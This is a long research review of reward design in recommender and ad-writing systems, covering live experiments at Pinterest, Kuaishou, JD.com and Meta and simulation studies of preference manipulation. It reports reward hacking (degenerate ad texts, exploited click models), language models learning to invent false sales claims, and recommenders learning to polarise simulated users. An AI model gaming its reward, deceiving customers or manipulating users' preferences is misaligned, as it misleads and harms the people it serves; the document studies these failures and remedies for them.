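The score was not necessarily wrong, even though the paper's title calls the collapse "hacking", because a popular product is a likely next purchase for many people. The results on beauty products look more like an omission, since nothing in the reward encourages variety. On sports goods, accuracy fell along with variety, which suggests that the recommender was also exploiting errors in the score or losing useful knowledge from its earlier training.

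### Sales pitches for simulated customers

A recommender chooses among existing products, but a language model can also write the advertisement and invent claims that help sell the product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

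For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 customers with different personal profiles, simulated by another language model, chose between them. The researchers kept the pitch that most customers preferred and trained the model to imitate it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Both methods are supervised learning on selected examples, not reinforcement learning in the sense used here. Still, the customers' choices work much like a reward, and a reinforcement learning system trained on them would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

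The sales figure measures wins in direct comparisons, not purchases. Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained model's about 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The 14.0% is the relative increase in pitches with a misleading claim in a different run, which also used comments. Their share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand pitches.

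| Model and training | Wins above an even split | Misleading pitches before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The 14% increase in misleading claims for Llama is hard to distinguish from noise. El and Zou used a language model to detect these claims and ran it three times. In two of the runs, it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before training and after training with comments, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

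The increase is clearer for Qwen, at 57% when it learned only from winning pitches, but that model gained almost no sales. Training on the preferred pitches seems to have made Qwen less accurate without making it more persuasive, which does not fit the idea of a bargain in which a seller trades honesty for success.

Misleading claims rose fairly consistently after training, but the size of the increase is uncertain. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar traits, misleading claims again rose for both models and both methods. The largest increase was from 2.44% to 3.58%, and in that case every run after training had a higher rate than every run before it. In a check against human judgement, the detector missed two of ten misleading pitches and flagged none of ten honest ones.

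In a related test, the models wrote social media posts about news stories, and simulated users chose the more engaging one. When training included comments, false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in Llama's.

The false sales claims probably arose because the simulated customers saw only the two pitches and could not check them against the product. An invented feature was therefore as attractive to them as a real one. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the original listing did not mention the material. The models were instructed to be truthful, but training examples were selected without regard to whether the pitches were true.

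### Reactions that stored data cannot contain

El and Zou also showed pairs of descriptions to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result and suggests that the gain in persuasion is real. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They did not buy anything, so the test did not measure returns or bad reviews caused by false claims, such as one about the material of a watch case. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may punish invented claims, which could reduce the incentive to make them.

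The bidding tests also leave out reactions from users and competitors. Wu and colleagues had no record of whether people would have clicked on advertisements that lost their auctions, so they scored policies by predicted clicks. A policy that reaches 0.893 of the optimum by this measure may do worse in real clicks if the predictions are poor. In replays of old auctions, a bid wins if it beats the recorded price, but live competitors might respond by raising their own bids.

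For recommenders, the hit rate has a similar limit. It counts a suggestion as correct only if the person later chose that product, and people mostly choose from what a shop has already shown them. If the customer would have loved the beard oil but the shop never displayed it, recommending it counts as a miss. The measured loss from centring may therefore be larger than the real one. It may also be smaller, because nobody knows whether shoppers would welcome the 1,830 different top products or find many of them irrelevant.

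Old purchase records also cannot show what happens when a new policy runs for months. Someone who sees the same bestseller on every visit might buy it, learn to ignore the recommendations or come to prefer bestsellers.

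## Simulations of policies that change what users want

A simulation can show how users might change over months with a new policy, but only under the rules that researchers write for them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the idea behind these simulations. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that a system trained to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable. The argument has three premises:

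1. Some users earn the system more reward than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that people with strong preferences may engage more.
2. What the system shows people affects what they like later.
3. Training rewards the policy over a period long enough to include the later gain, and it finds the behaviour that produces that gain.

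If all three conditions hold, training favours policies that change users, even though the reward counts only clicks and nobody asked the system to influence anyone. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can raise the reward by leading directly to a click or by changing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The second path makes it possible, but not certain, that the system will learn to tamper.

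*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) likewise distinguishes whether an incentive exists, whether a learner can discover it, and whether the learner acts on it. The first two premises establish only that the incentive exists.

### How the horizon changes the choice

Suppose a policy recommends one item today and one tomorrow, and earns 1 for each click. The click probabilities below are invented.

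| Today's item | Click today | Click tomorrow | Return, γ = 0 | Return, γ = 0.5 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery video, which suits the user's present taste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.95 |
| Angry political video, which creates a taste for more | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.70 | **1.02** |
| Misleading headline, which costs trust | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.60** | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The discount factor γ alone determines which item the policy recommends. A policy that looks only one step ahead recommends the misleading headline. With a moderate γ, the policy recommends the cookery video, and once γ exceeds two-thirds, it recommends the political video.

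A short horizon is therefore an incomplete remedy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points by showing him the first one, but this converts him, and each later one earns 100. Converting him increases total reward only if the horizon is at least three steps. They also prove a more general result for users with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can cause an irreversible switch from one to the other. If the average reward is higher after the switch, causing it is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. But a longer horizon can also reveal the harm done by clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored it.

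Krueger and colleagues argue that a short-sighted learner has no incentive to change its users, while Carroll and colleagues count clickbait as a counterexample. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Carroll and colleagues count any change that every optimal policy causes as incentivized, even if it is a side effect. The damage that the policy with γ = 0 does to the user's trust therefore counts, although the policy gains nothing from it.

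The calculation also does not measure whether the influence is good or bad. The same numbers could apply to a system that helps someone discover a hobby, with a first guitar lesson in place of the political video.

### Long-term behaviour from short-term training

Setting γ to 0 does not always make a system short-sighted. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step, so a learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Learners almost never cooperated under ordinary training, but many did when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when these replacements were made.

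Q-learning, another common method, failed the same test without any selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the points earned by its earlier cooperation.

A company that keeps launching whichever ranker wins its live tests is also selecting for rankers that do well on those tests. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that repeated retraining and tuning might push even supervised systems towards long-term manipulation, which would mean the problem can arise without reinforcement learning.

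Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site, where a small neural network learned to predict which type of article each type of user would click. Seeing an article always raised users' interest in its topic. Users visited more often if the top article interested them and less often if it did not. The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training of 20 learners, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

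With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user still visited. Accuracy explains part of the change in interests, because an accurate recommender shows each user the same topics repeatedly. At equal accuracy, selection changed interests more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

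Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation guarantees some drift because exposure always raises interest. Their result concerns how much selection adds to that drift. Users who grew bored with a repeated topic might drift much less.

As a remedy, they proposed rotating the learners among separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation and found that rotation slowed the drift at first but also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

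### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested reinforcement learning with a long horizon (γ = 0.999). Their recommender showed a user 30 articles in turn, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each right-wing article shown multiplied this user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75%. Left-wing articles had the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking right-wing articles, and centrists did not change. The rule is a simplified version of the research finding that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

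Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by polarising a user. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If the recommender instead showed ten right-wing articles first, and these were enough to reach the ceiling, they would bring about one click and the 20 left-wing articles that followed would bring 15, for a total of about 16.

The trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing the user's leanings, the second quarter showing mostly opposing articles, and the second half showing mostly articles the user agreed with. It showed centrists what they already liked. It followed the same pattern with users whose click rates it had not encountered in training.

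A much cruder rule, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to the one with the highest click rate, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on deliberate polarisation when a comparable reward was available without it. But the similar rewards also suggest that polarisation added little, and a small advantage would be harder to detect in noisy data from real people. The comparison is also imperfect, because about a third of the crude rule's random choices for a partisan user came from the opposing side.

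The result depends on how the simulated readers react. If opposing articles made them more moderate, showing those articles would reduce later clicks instead of increasing them. The experiment shows that standard training can produce a policy that polarises people when doing so increases later clicks, but the researchers designed the simulation to make this possible.

### Penalising drift

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a policy would change users' preferences before launching it. They trained a neural network on 7,500 logged histories, each ten steps long, to infer users' changing preferences from their choices. They could then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new policy. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because logs don't record preferences.

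The logs also came from simulated users, whose tastes were directions on a circle. These users gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. They all started near 130°, but their choices were less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could get more reward by moving them there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learning policy would act on its incentive to manipulate.

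They valued the items each user chose in three ways: by the user's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They trained the penalised policies on all three values, weighted equally.

| Policy | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
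| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon policy drove users towards a single region of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The one-step policy moved users the same way, but less strongly.

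The penalty kept users closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but under the long-horizon policy engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The penalised policy's higher sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the policy was trained to maximise that sum.

Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained policies on the learned user model instead, the penalised policy again did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised policy. The learned model ranked the two policies correctly, but it understated the harm by estimating the unpenalised policy's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

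### Ignoring the path through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive to change users' preferences without penalising every change. Their *path-specific objective* calculates future rewards as if the user's preferences had developed under some default behaviour. A policy can still respond when people's tastes change, but it gets no reward for changing them.

In the two-day example, suppose the default is the cookery video and γ is 0.9. If the calculation holds both taste and trust at their default levels, every item has a 0.5 chance of a click tomorrow. The political video's return falls from 1.02 to 0.75, below the cookery video's 0.95. But the misleading headline's return rises from 0.78 to 1.05, the highest of all, because the calculation leaves out the trust that the headline destroys. If the calculation holds only taste at its default level, the headline's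 return stays at 0.78 and the cookery video has the highest return. The designer therefore has to decide which changes in the user may count toward the policy's return.

Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation, protecting users' interests but not their loyalty, since a site may reasonably earn loyalty through good service. They tried three defaults: frozen interests, random recommendations, and a simple rule for how interests grow. Across 100 repetitions, all three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time.

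None of the simulated policies stopped users' interests from drifting. Even completely random recommendations changed those interests, because seeing a topic always made users like it more. Removing a system's incentive to change users' interests makes it safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. The method is also hard to apply to real people, because no experiment can measure the path-specific effect beyond a single step without further assumptions.

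### Choosing a baseline

Both remedies measure influence against what would otherwise have happened, and the choice of comparison can determine whether a policy appears to raise or lower a user's interest in a topic. Suppose political videos make up 40% of a user's choices at first and 45% after a year with a new policy. After the same year, the share would have been 50% with a chronological feed and 30% without the platform. The policy has raised the user's interest by 5 points relative to the start and by 15 relative to no platform, but lowered it by 5 relative to the chronological feed.

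Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to record, but measuring change against them makes all learning suspect. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, although a random feed also influences people. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues added that the "natural" change in preferences might make people more polarised, so a policy that stays close to it isn't necessarily harmless.

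*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total shift in a person's preferences and the shift at each step. It lets the baseline vary with cultural and developmental context. Such limits could prevent sudden changes, but the platform would still need to choose the baseline and find a way to measure preferences.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. For example, a system that serves a person's initial preferences would keep showing conspiracy theories indefinitely to someone who already believes them. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every set of preferences the user might come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

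Platforms could also ask people how they want to change. The 2023 paper suggests asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of any change. The first answer is a better check, because successful manipulation may also make users approve of the change. A platform that earns money from users' attention has a conflict of interest in acting on either answer.

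### Could a real system learn this?

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Russell's argument in principle but doubts that it describes existing systems. Its author expects any gain from making people more predictable to be too small to detect amid random variation and the larger gains from serving their current tastes.

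If one recommendation raises the chance of a particular later click from 10% to 10.1%, a simple experiment would need roughly 1.4 million users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large platforms have that many users, but a policy would have to find such effects among millions of items and their possible sequences. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that if each recommendation changes tastes only slightly, manipulation takes many steps, and reinforcement learning has trouble with such long horizons.

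Many published systems use time horizons too short to give direct credit for a change in taste that takes months to increase the reward. Pinterest's advertising policies consider a single step, and the return in YouTube's 2018 system covered 4 to 10 hours.

Engineers can partly avoid the noise by rewarding early signs of long-term use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes signals that arrive sooner and in much larger numbers than retention data, including "rabbit hole" browsing from one pin to the next. In long-running live tests, the method raised both engagement and retention. The paper does not establish that users' tastes changed, but if influencing users raised these signals, their frequency would make that influence easier for a system to learn.

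*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who try to limit changes in their opinions by sometimes ignoring recommendations. Under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop affecting those opinions directly. By contrast, *SimUSER* (2025) used a language model to simulate 50 users and showed them only action and horror films. The simulated users tended to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages. The feed was fixed, so no policy had learned to cause the change. The language model may also have been reproducing descriptions of human behaviour from its training data, so this is weak evidence about real viewers.

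### Looking for the effect on real platforms

If people watch more political videos after a new policy launches, their tastes may have changed, or the system may have learned what they already liked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that these explanations are hard to tell apart when a system keeps learning from its users.

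In a field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign showed people content that their feeds had rarely offered. Their reactions gave the recommender new information, and their feeds remained different after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender detecting interests people already had, not to the campaign creating new ones.

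Large experiments can measure how recommendations affect what users choose more easily than how they affect what users like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix showed each group more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, to measure how recommendations redirect viewing. A user who watches a film because it appears on the home screen may not have come to like films more.

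Ordinary logs may also help. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes recording both the items a partly random recommender showed and those it could have shown, with their relative probabilities. Analysts can then estimate the effect of showing one kind of item instead of another without running a new experiment. A slow change produced by hundreds of recommendations would be harder to isolate.

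Evidence on broader changes is inconclusive. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* discusses limitations in the design of research on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. That research reportedly found that the platforms' algorithms raised engagement without affecting political attitudes. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, call the evidence for such effects mixed and note that studies define them differently.

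A more direct test would randomly assign people to two policies with the same reward but different horizons. After several months, both groups would see the same randomly chosen items for a while, so any remaining difference in their choices could not come from what the feed was currently offering. According to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), creators and the wider system adapt mainly to the policy that most users see, so a small test might still miss part of the effect. The test would also need to separate tastes from knowledge, since people may click on a channel simply because an earlier feed introduced them to it.

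## Live experiments that changed the reward

The clearest test of a reward is a live experiment that gives two groups of users policies differing only in the reward. Few published experiments isolate the reward this well. Pinterest's comes closest, while most of Kuaishou's also changed the model or the training data.

### Pinterest's reward for ranking advertisements

The reward for Pinterest's policy for setting ranking weights, described earlier, is estimated revenue plus bonuses for clicks, long clicks (over 30 seconds) and purchases. All the probabilities in this reward come from prediction models, so it includes no actual clicks or purchases. A live test therefore also checks whether people behave as the models predict.

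Yang and colleagues tested three versions of the reward against hand-set weights. The table gives the changes for the traffic that the policy handled.

| Reward | Revenue | Impressions | Click-through rate | Long clicks per impression | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.64% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus the same click bonuses for every campaign | −1.29% | −1.04% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
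| Revenue plus bonuses that depend on the type of campaign | −0.16% | −0.08% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

Rewarding revenue alone reduced engagement considerably and raised revenue very slightly. Yang and colleagues call the revenue gain clearly positive, but they report no significance test for it. The revenue loss in the last row is almost as large as this gain, and it was not statistically significant.

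The 6.29% fall in the conversion rate is surprising, because the revenue from a conversion campaign depends on the probability of a purchase. High bids may explain the fall. For example, if one advertiser bids $60 per purchase and has a 0.1% chance of making a sale, while another bids $20 and has a 0.25% chance, the first advertisement is worth 6 cents and the second 5 cents. A policy that maximises revenue would choose the first, although the second is two and a half times as likely to lead to a purchase.

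All three versions used the same training method, so the large differences in clicks come mainly from the reward. But Pinterest appears to have tested the versions in separate experiments, so the rows are only indirectly comparable. Long clicks also rose, so accidental clicks probably don't explain the result, although a misleading advertisement can also hold someone's attention for 30 seconds.

The shared click bonuses worked badly for impression campaigns, in which advertisers pay for each showing rather than each click. The click-through rate of these campaigns rose by 15.87%, but their impressions fell by 2.41% and their revenue by 1.43%.

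Yang and colleagues then removed the click bonuses for impression campaigns and scaled up the revenue term to compensate. Without the scaling, requests with smaller rewards would have influenced the policy less, because this training method adjusts the policy in proportion to the reward. Impressions now rose by 0.33% and revenue by 0.21%, while the gain in click-through rate shrank to 0.97%.

Conversion campaigns had a similar problem. With click bonuses in the reward, their click-through rate rose by 10.11% and their revenue by 1.20%, but their conversion rate fell by 1.09%. When the reward included a bonus only for purchases, the conversion rate rose by 0.28% and revenue by 0.17%. The click-through rate still rose by 8.28%, perhaps because advertisements that lead to purchases also tend to attract clicks.

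Across the whole platform, the version with separate bonuses raised the click-through rate by 1.62%, revenue by 0.27% and the conversion rate by 0.67%. Pinterest considers a 0.5% rise in the click-through rate substantial.

### Watch time against other reactions

An earlier test at Kuaishou shows how a combined reward can neglect rare reactions. Every view produces some watch time, but in a public dataset of 68 million short-video views, people liked only 1.6% of the videos and commented on 0.24%. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared three policies with the platform's usual supervised ranker.

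| Reward | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time plus weighted interactions | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Watch time, while staying close to the interactions-only policy | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

On this platform, a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions is statistically significant. By that standard, the weighted sum raised watch time and reduced comments. Rewarding interactions alone also raised watch time, possibly because people share videos they enjoy.

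Kuaishou's engineers trained the third policy in two stages. They first trained a policy on interactions alone, then trained another on watch time and penalised it for moving away from the first. This method sets no minimum number of shares or comments, although they call it a constraint. The strength of the penalty needs tuning, much as a weight does. In offline tests, interactions fell when the penalty was very weak or very strong.

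Cai and colleagues attribute the fall in comments to a natural trade-off between watching and commenting. The fall could also come from the reward, which treats a share, a download and a comment as equivalent, so a policy loses no reward if a video that people share replaces one that they comment on.

The weighted sum performed poorly partly because the policy failed to learn enough from the rarer signals. It relied on a single estimate of future reward, which watch time dominated. In an offline test, such a policy increased presses of the "hate" button by an estimated 28.1% compared with imitating the logged recommendations. A policy with a separate estimate for each reaction reduced them by 8.5%.

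Two years later, Kuaishou faced a similar conflict in its generative recommender. The *OneRec Technical Report* first used a single reward, the predicted probability that the user would view the video. The table compares OneRec, generating 128 candidates per request, with Kuaishou's older recommender.

| | Time in the app | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | +1.11% | +4.61% | −12.75% |
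| With reinforcement learning | +1.49% | +5.22% | −15.06% |

People spent more time watching but viewed far fewer videos. Most of that drop occurred even without reinforcement learning, so the training reward explains only a small part of it.

When the engineers used P-Score, the learned mixture of many reactions, as the reward, training no longer reduced the number of videos viewed. Compared with OneRec without this reward, time in the app rose by 0.26%, watch time by 0.21% and videos viewed by 0.17%. The gain in time was somewhat smaller than with the narrower reward.

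### Codes that match no video

Reinforcement learning also caused a failure in OneRec that had little to do with what the reward measured. The model recommends a video by generating a three-part code, and each part has 8,192 possible values. There are about 550 billion possible codes but only billions of videos on Kuaishou, so most codes match no video. The model mostly generated valid codes before reinforcement learning, but more than half were invalid afterwards.

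Kuaishou's engineers attribute this to a "squeezing effect":

1. The training rule lowers the probability of a video that scores below average.
2. Most of the probability moves to the code that the model already considers most likely.
3. Other valid codes become so unlikely that their probabilities are close to those of invalid codes.
4. When the model generates many candidates, invalid codes therefore appear among them much more often.

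The engineers addressed the problem with a *format reward*. They checked five of the 128 codes generated for a request and gave a reward of 1 for each valid one. They ignored invalid codes rather than penalising them, because penalties had caused the problem.

When the engineers checked the five most likely codes, those soon became 100% valid, but the valid share of all 128 rose and then fell. The model had improved only on the codes the reward covered. When they checked five codes chosen at random, the valid share of all 128 reached 95% and did not decline. In a live test, the format reward raised time in the app by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%.

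The engineers also changed the reward to limit videos from viral content farms, by reducing those videos' P-Scores as described earlier. With an illustrative reduction factor of 0.5, a content-farm video with a P-Score of 0.30 drops to 0.15 and ranks below an original video at 0.20. One that starts at 0.50 drops to 0.25 and still ranks above the original, so the most appealing content-farm videos can stay in the feed.

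The reduction fixed an omission in the reward. A traditional recommender could also exert such control by multiplying the same videos' scores by the same factor just before showing the list, so the engineers go too far in calling it fundamentally unavailable in those systems.

### Predicted scores and real feedback

Rewards that come from a prediction model can rise without any change in real behaviour. For example, OneRec's predicted viewing probability rose by 5.6% when Kuaishou's engineers trained it on its own latest recommendations instead of those of the original model. Its advantage in app time over the older recommender only rose from 1.51% to 1.56%. Kuaishou considers a change of 0.1% in app time significant, so this smaller difference may be zero. The engineers attribute the mismatch to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

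The online retailer JD.com found a larger gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, rewarded a product recommender with scores from the company's click-prediction model. This model ranks a product that a person clicked above one that they did not about 76% of the time.

Training on the scores alone raised them but made the recommender less accurate at predicting people's next choices, so the team combined the scores with ordinary supervised training. Offline, the average score of the top ten recommendations rose by about 21%, from 0.198 to 0.239. In a two-week live test, the click-through rate changed by −0.09% and the time people spent by +0.01%, neither statistically significant.

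Xu and colleagues then used the scores only for training examples that met two conditions:

- The recommender had ranked the product that the person actually chose outside the top third of its candidates, so it had something to learn.
- The click model ranked that product in the top third and placed five unrelated products in the bottom tenth, so its scores seemed reliable for this person.

In an analysis with 50 candidates per person, only 11.6% of examples met these conditions. Ranking by the click model's scores moved the chosen product up by less than half a place on average across all examples, but by about 23 places among those that met the conditions.

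In a live test of about a week, the selective version raised the click-through rate by 0.27%, time spent by 0.23% and views of product pages by 0.43%, all statistically significant. Its predicted scores peaked slightly lower than those of the unselective version, so choosing between the two by reward would have favoured the wrong one. The two versions were tested at different times against different control groups, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

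The same JD.com researchers also found that more training data could make the problem worse. When they enlarged the training set for the standard method, the recommender exploited errors in the click model and its accuracy dropped sharply. They therefore limited training to one week of data.

A reward model can also help choose among finished recommendations. In a week-long test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, OneRec alone roughly matched the older system's time in the app (+0.01%), but likes fell by 2.00% and follows by 2.88%. When a reward model also selected from the generated videos, time in the app rose by 0.54%, likes by 2.43% and follows by 3.24%. Training on the reward had evidently not taught the policy everything the reward model could distinguish.

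OneRec-V2 introduced a reward based on real feedback, mainly playing time adjusted for a video's length. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares this direct feedback with the learned reward model and with a hybrid of the two. These are the results on the main Kuaishou app, relative to the first OneRec:

| | Learned reward model | Direct feedback | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
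| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Shares | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

All three versions also had a new model architecture, so the gains over the first OneRec do not come from the reward alone. The evidence that the learned model leads to more interactions is much stronger than the evidence that direct feedback leads to more time in the app. App time differs by only 0.03 percentage points, and by 0.05 on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app.

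Even large differences in comments are worth treating with some caution. When the engineers tested the same direct-feedback setup twice, comments on the main app rose by 6.39% in one test and 0.94% in the other.

These results offer little support for the claim that direct feedback mitigates reward hacking. If the policy had mainly exploited errors in the learned reward model, its predicted scores would have risen without much change in users' behaviour. But real comments rose by 15% and real shares by 12%, and time in the app rose about as much as with direct feedback.

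Direct feedback also led to a conflict between metrics in one run. When the engineers trained only on videos that the older recommender had shown, watch time on the main app rose by 1.05%, but comments fell by 4.98%, shares by 2.16% and videos viewed by 0.90%. Comments also fell by 4.86% on Kuaishou Lite, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The reward measured something close to watch time and did not include comments.

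The omission is only part of the explanation. The engineers kept the reward and the amount of data the same but added videos that OneRec itself had recommended to the training data. Watch time then rose by 0.65%, videos viewed by 0.72% and comments by 6.39%. The reward allowed the policy to trade comments for watch time, but the training data affected whether it did.

In its main live test, Kuaishou used only direct feedback, along with a larger model and longer viewing histories. Over one week, time spent rose by 0.47% in the Kuaishou app and 0.74% in Kuaishou Lite, and comments rose by about 5% in both.

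### Advertisements written to attract clicks

Meta used a reward model to train a language model that suggests new wordings for advertisers' texts. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model on about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their main text, so that it would give a higher score to the text with the higher click-through rate.

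The reward model picked the better text in only 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because the data are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the minimum in Meta's data. The better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would often appear to be wrong.

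Optimising such a weak reward worked at first. With further training, the scores kept rising but the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, which the engineers consider likely reward hacking. The model also tended to write overly long texts. The engineers added a penalty for length and another for moving too far from the original model. They then chose a version from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

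In a ten-week live test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 US advertisers either the new model or one trained to imitate selected examples. The new model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for this increase.

Part of the gain may come from the number of texts rather than better wording. Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more variations of their texts, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often. Having more texts to choose from could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better.

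Because the experiment compares reinforcement learning with imitation rather than comparing different rewards, it cannot show whether clicks were the right target. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click-through rate stands in for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady signal, and they report no effect on purchases. They also did not test whether the texts became less truthful, a risk that El and Zou found in their simulated sales pitches. Advertisers had to select each text before Facebook could show it, so they could reject false claims.

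### Fewer views for new videos

OneRec-V2 had a side effect that did not show up in the ordinary engagement metrics. In the main test, it handled only about a quarter of the experimental group's requests. Kuaishou's engineers also set up a separate group, with 1% of traffic, in which it handled every request.

Likes, follows, comments, saves and shares all rose in this group. The engineers give a range of 9.6% to 29.2%, although their results include a 31.0% rise in shares on Kuaishou Lite. Views of new videos fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. A measure called cluster density rose by 11.7% and 7.9%, which probably means that the recommended videos were more similar to each other. The engineers call both trends concerning.

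The reward has no term for new videos, and a video that nobody has seen has no playing time to earn it a positive reward, so the missing term is a plausible cause. But OneRec-V2 also has a different architecture from the first OneRec, and sending every request to OneRec-V2 may have bypassed older rules that promote new videos. The test cannot separate these causes.

A small experiment can also fail to show how a change affects creators. If 1% of users see 45% fewer new videos, creators as a group lose only about 0.45% of their early views, and few will notice. If the change applied to every user, creators would lose 45%, and some might stop posting. The supply of videos would then shrink, which could eventually reduce the engagement that the test measured.

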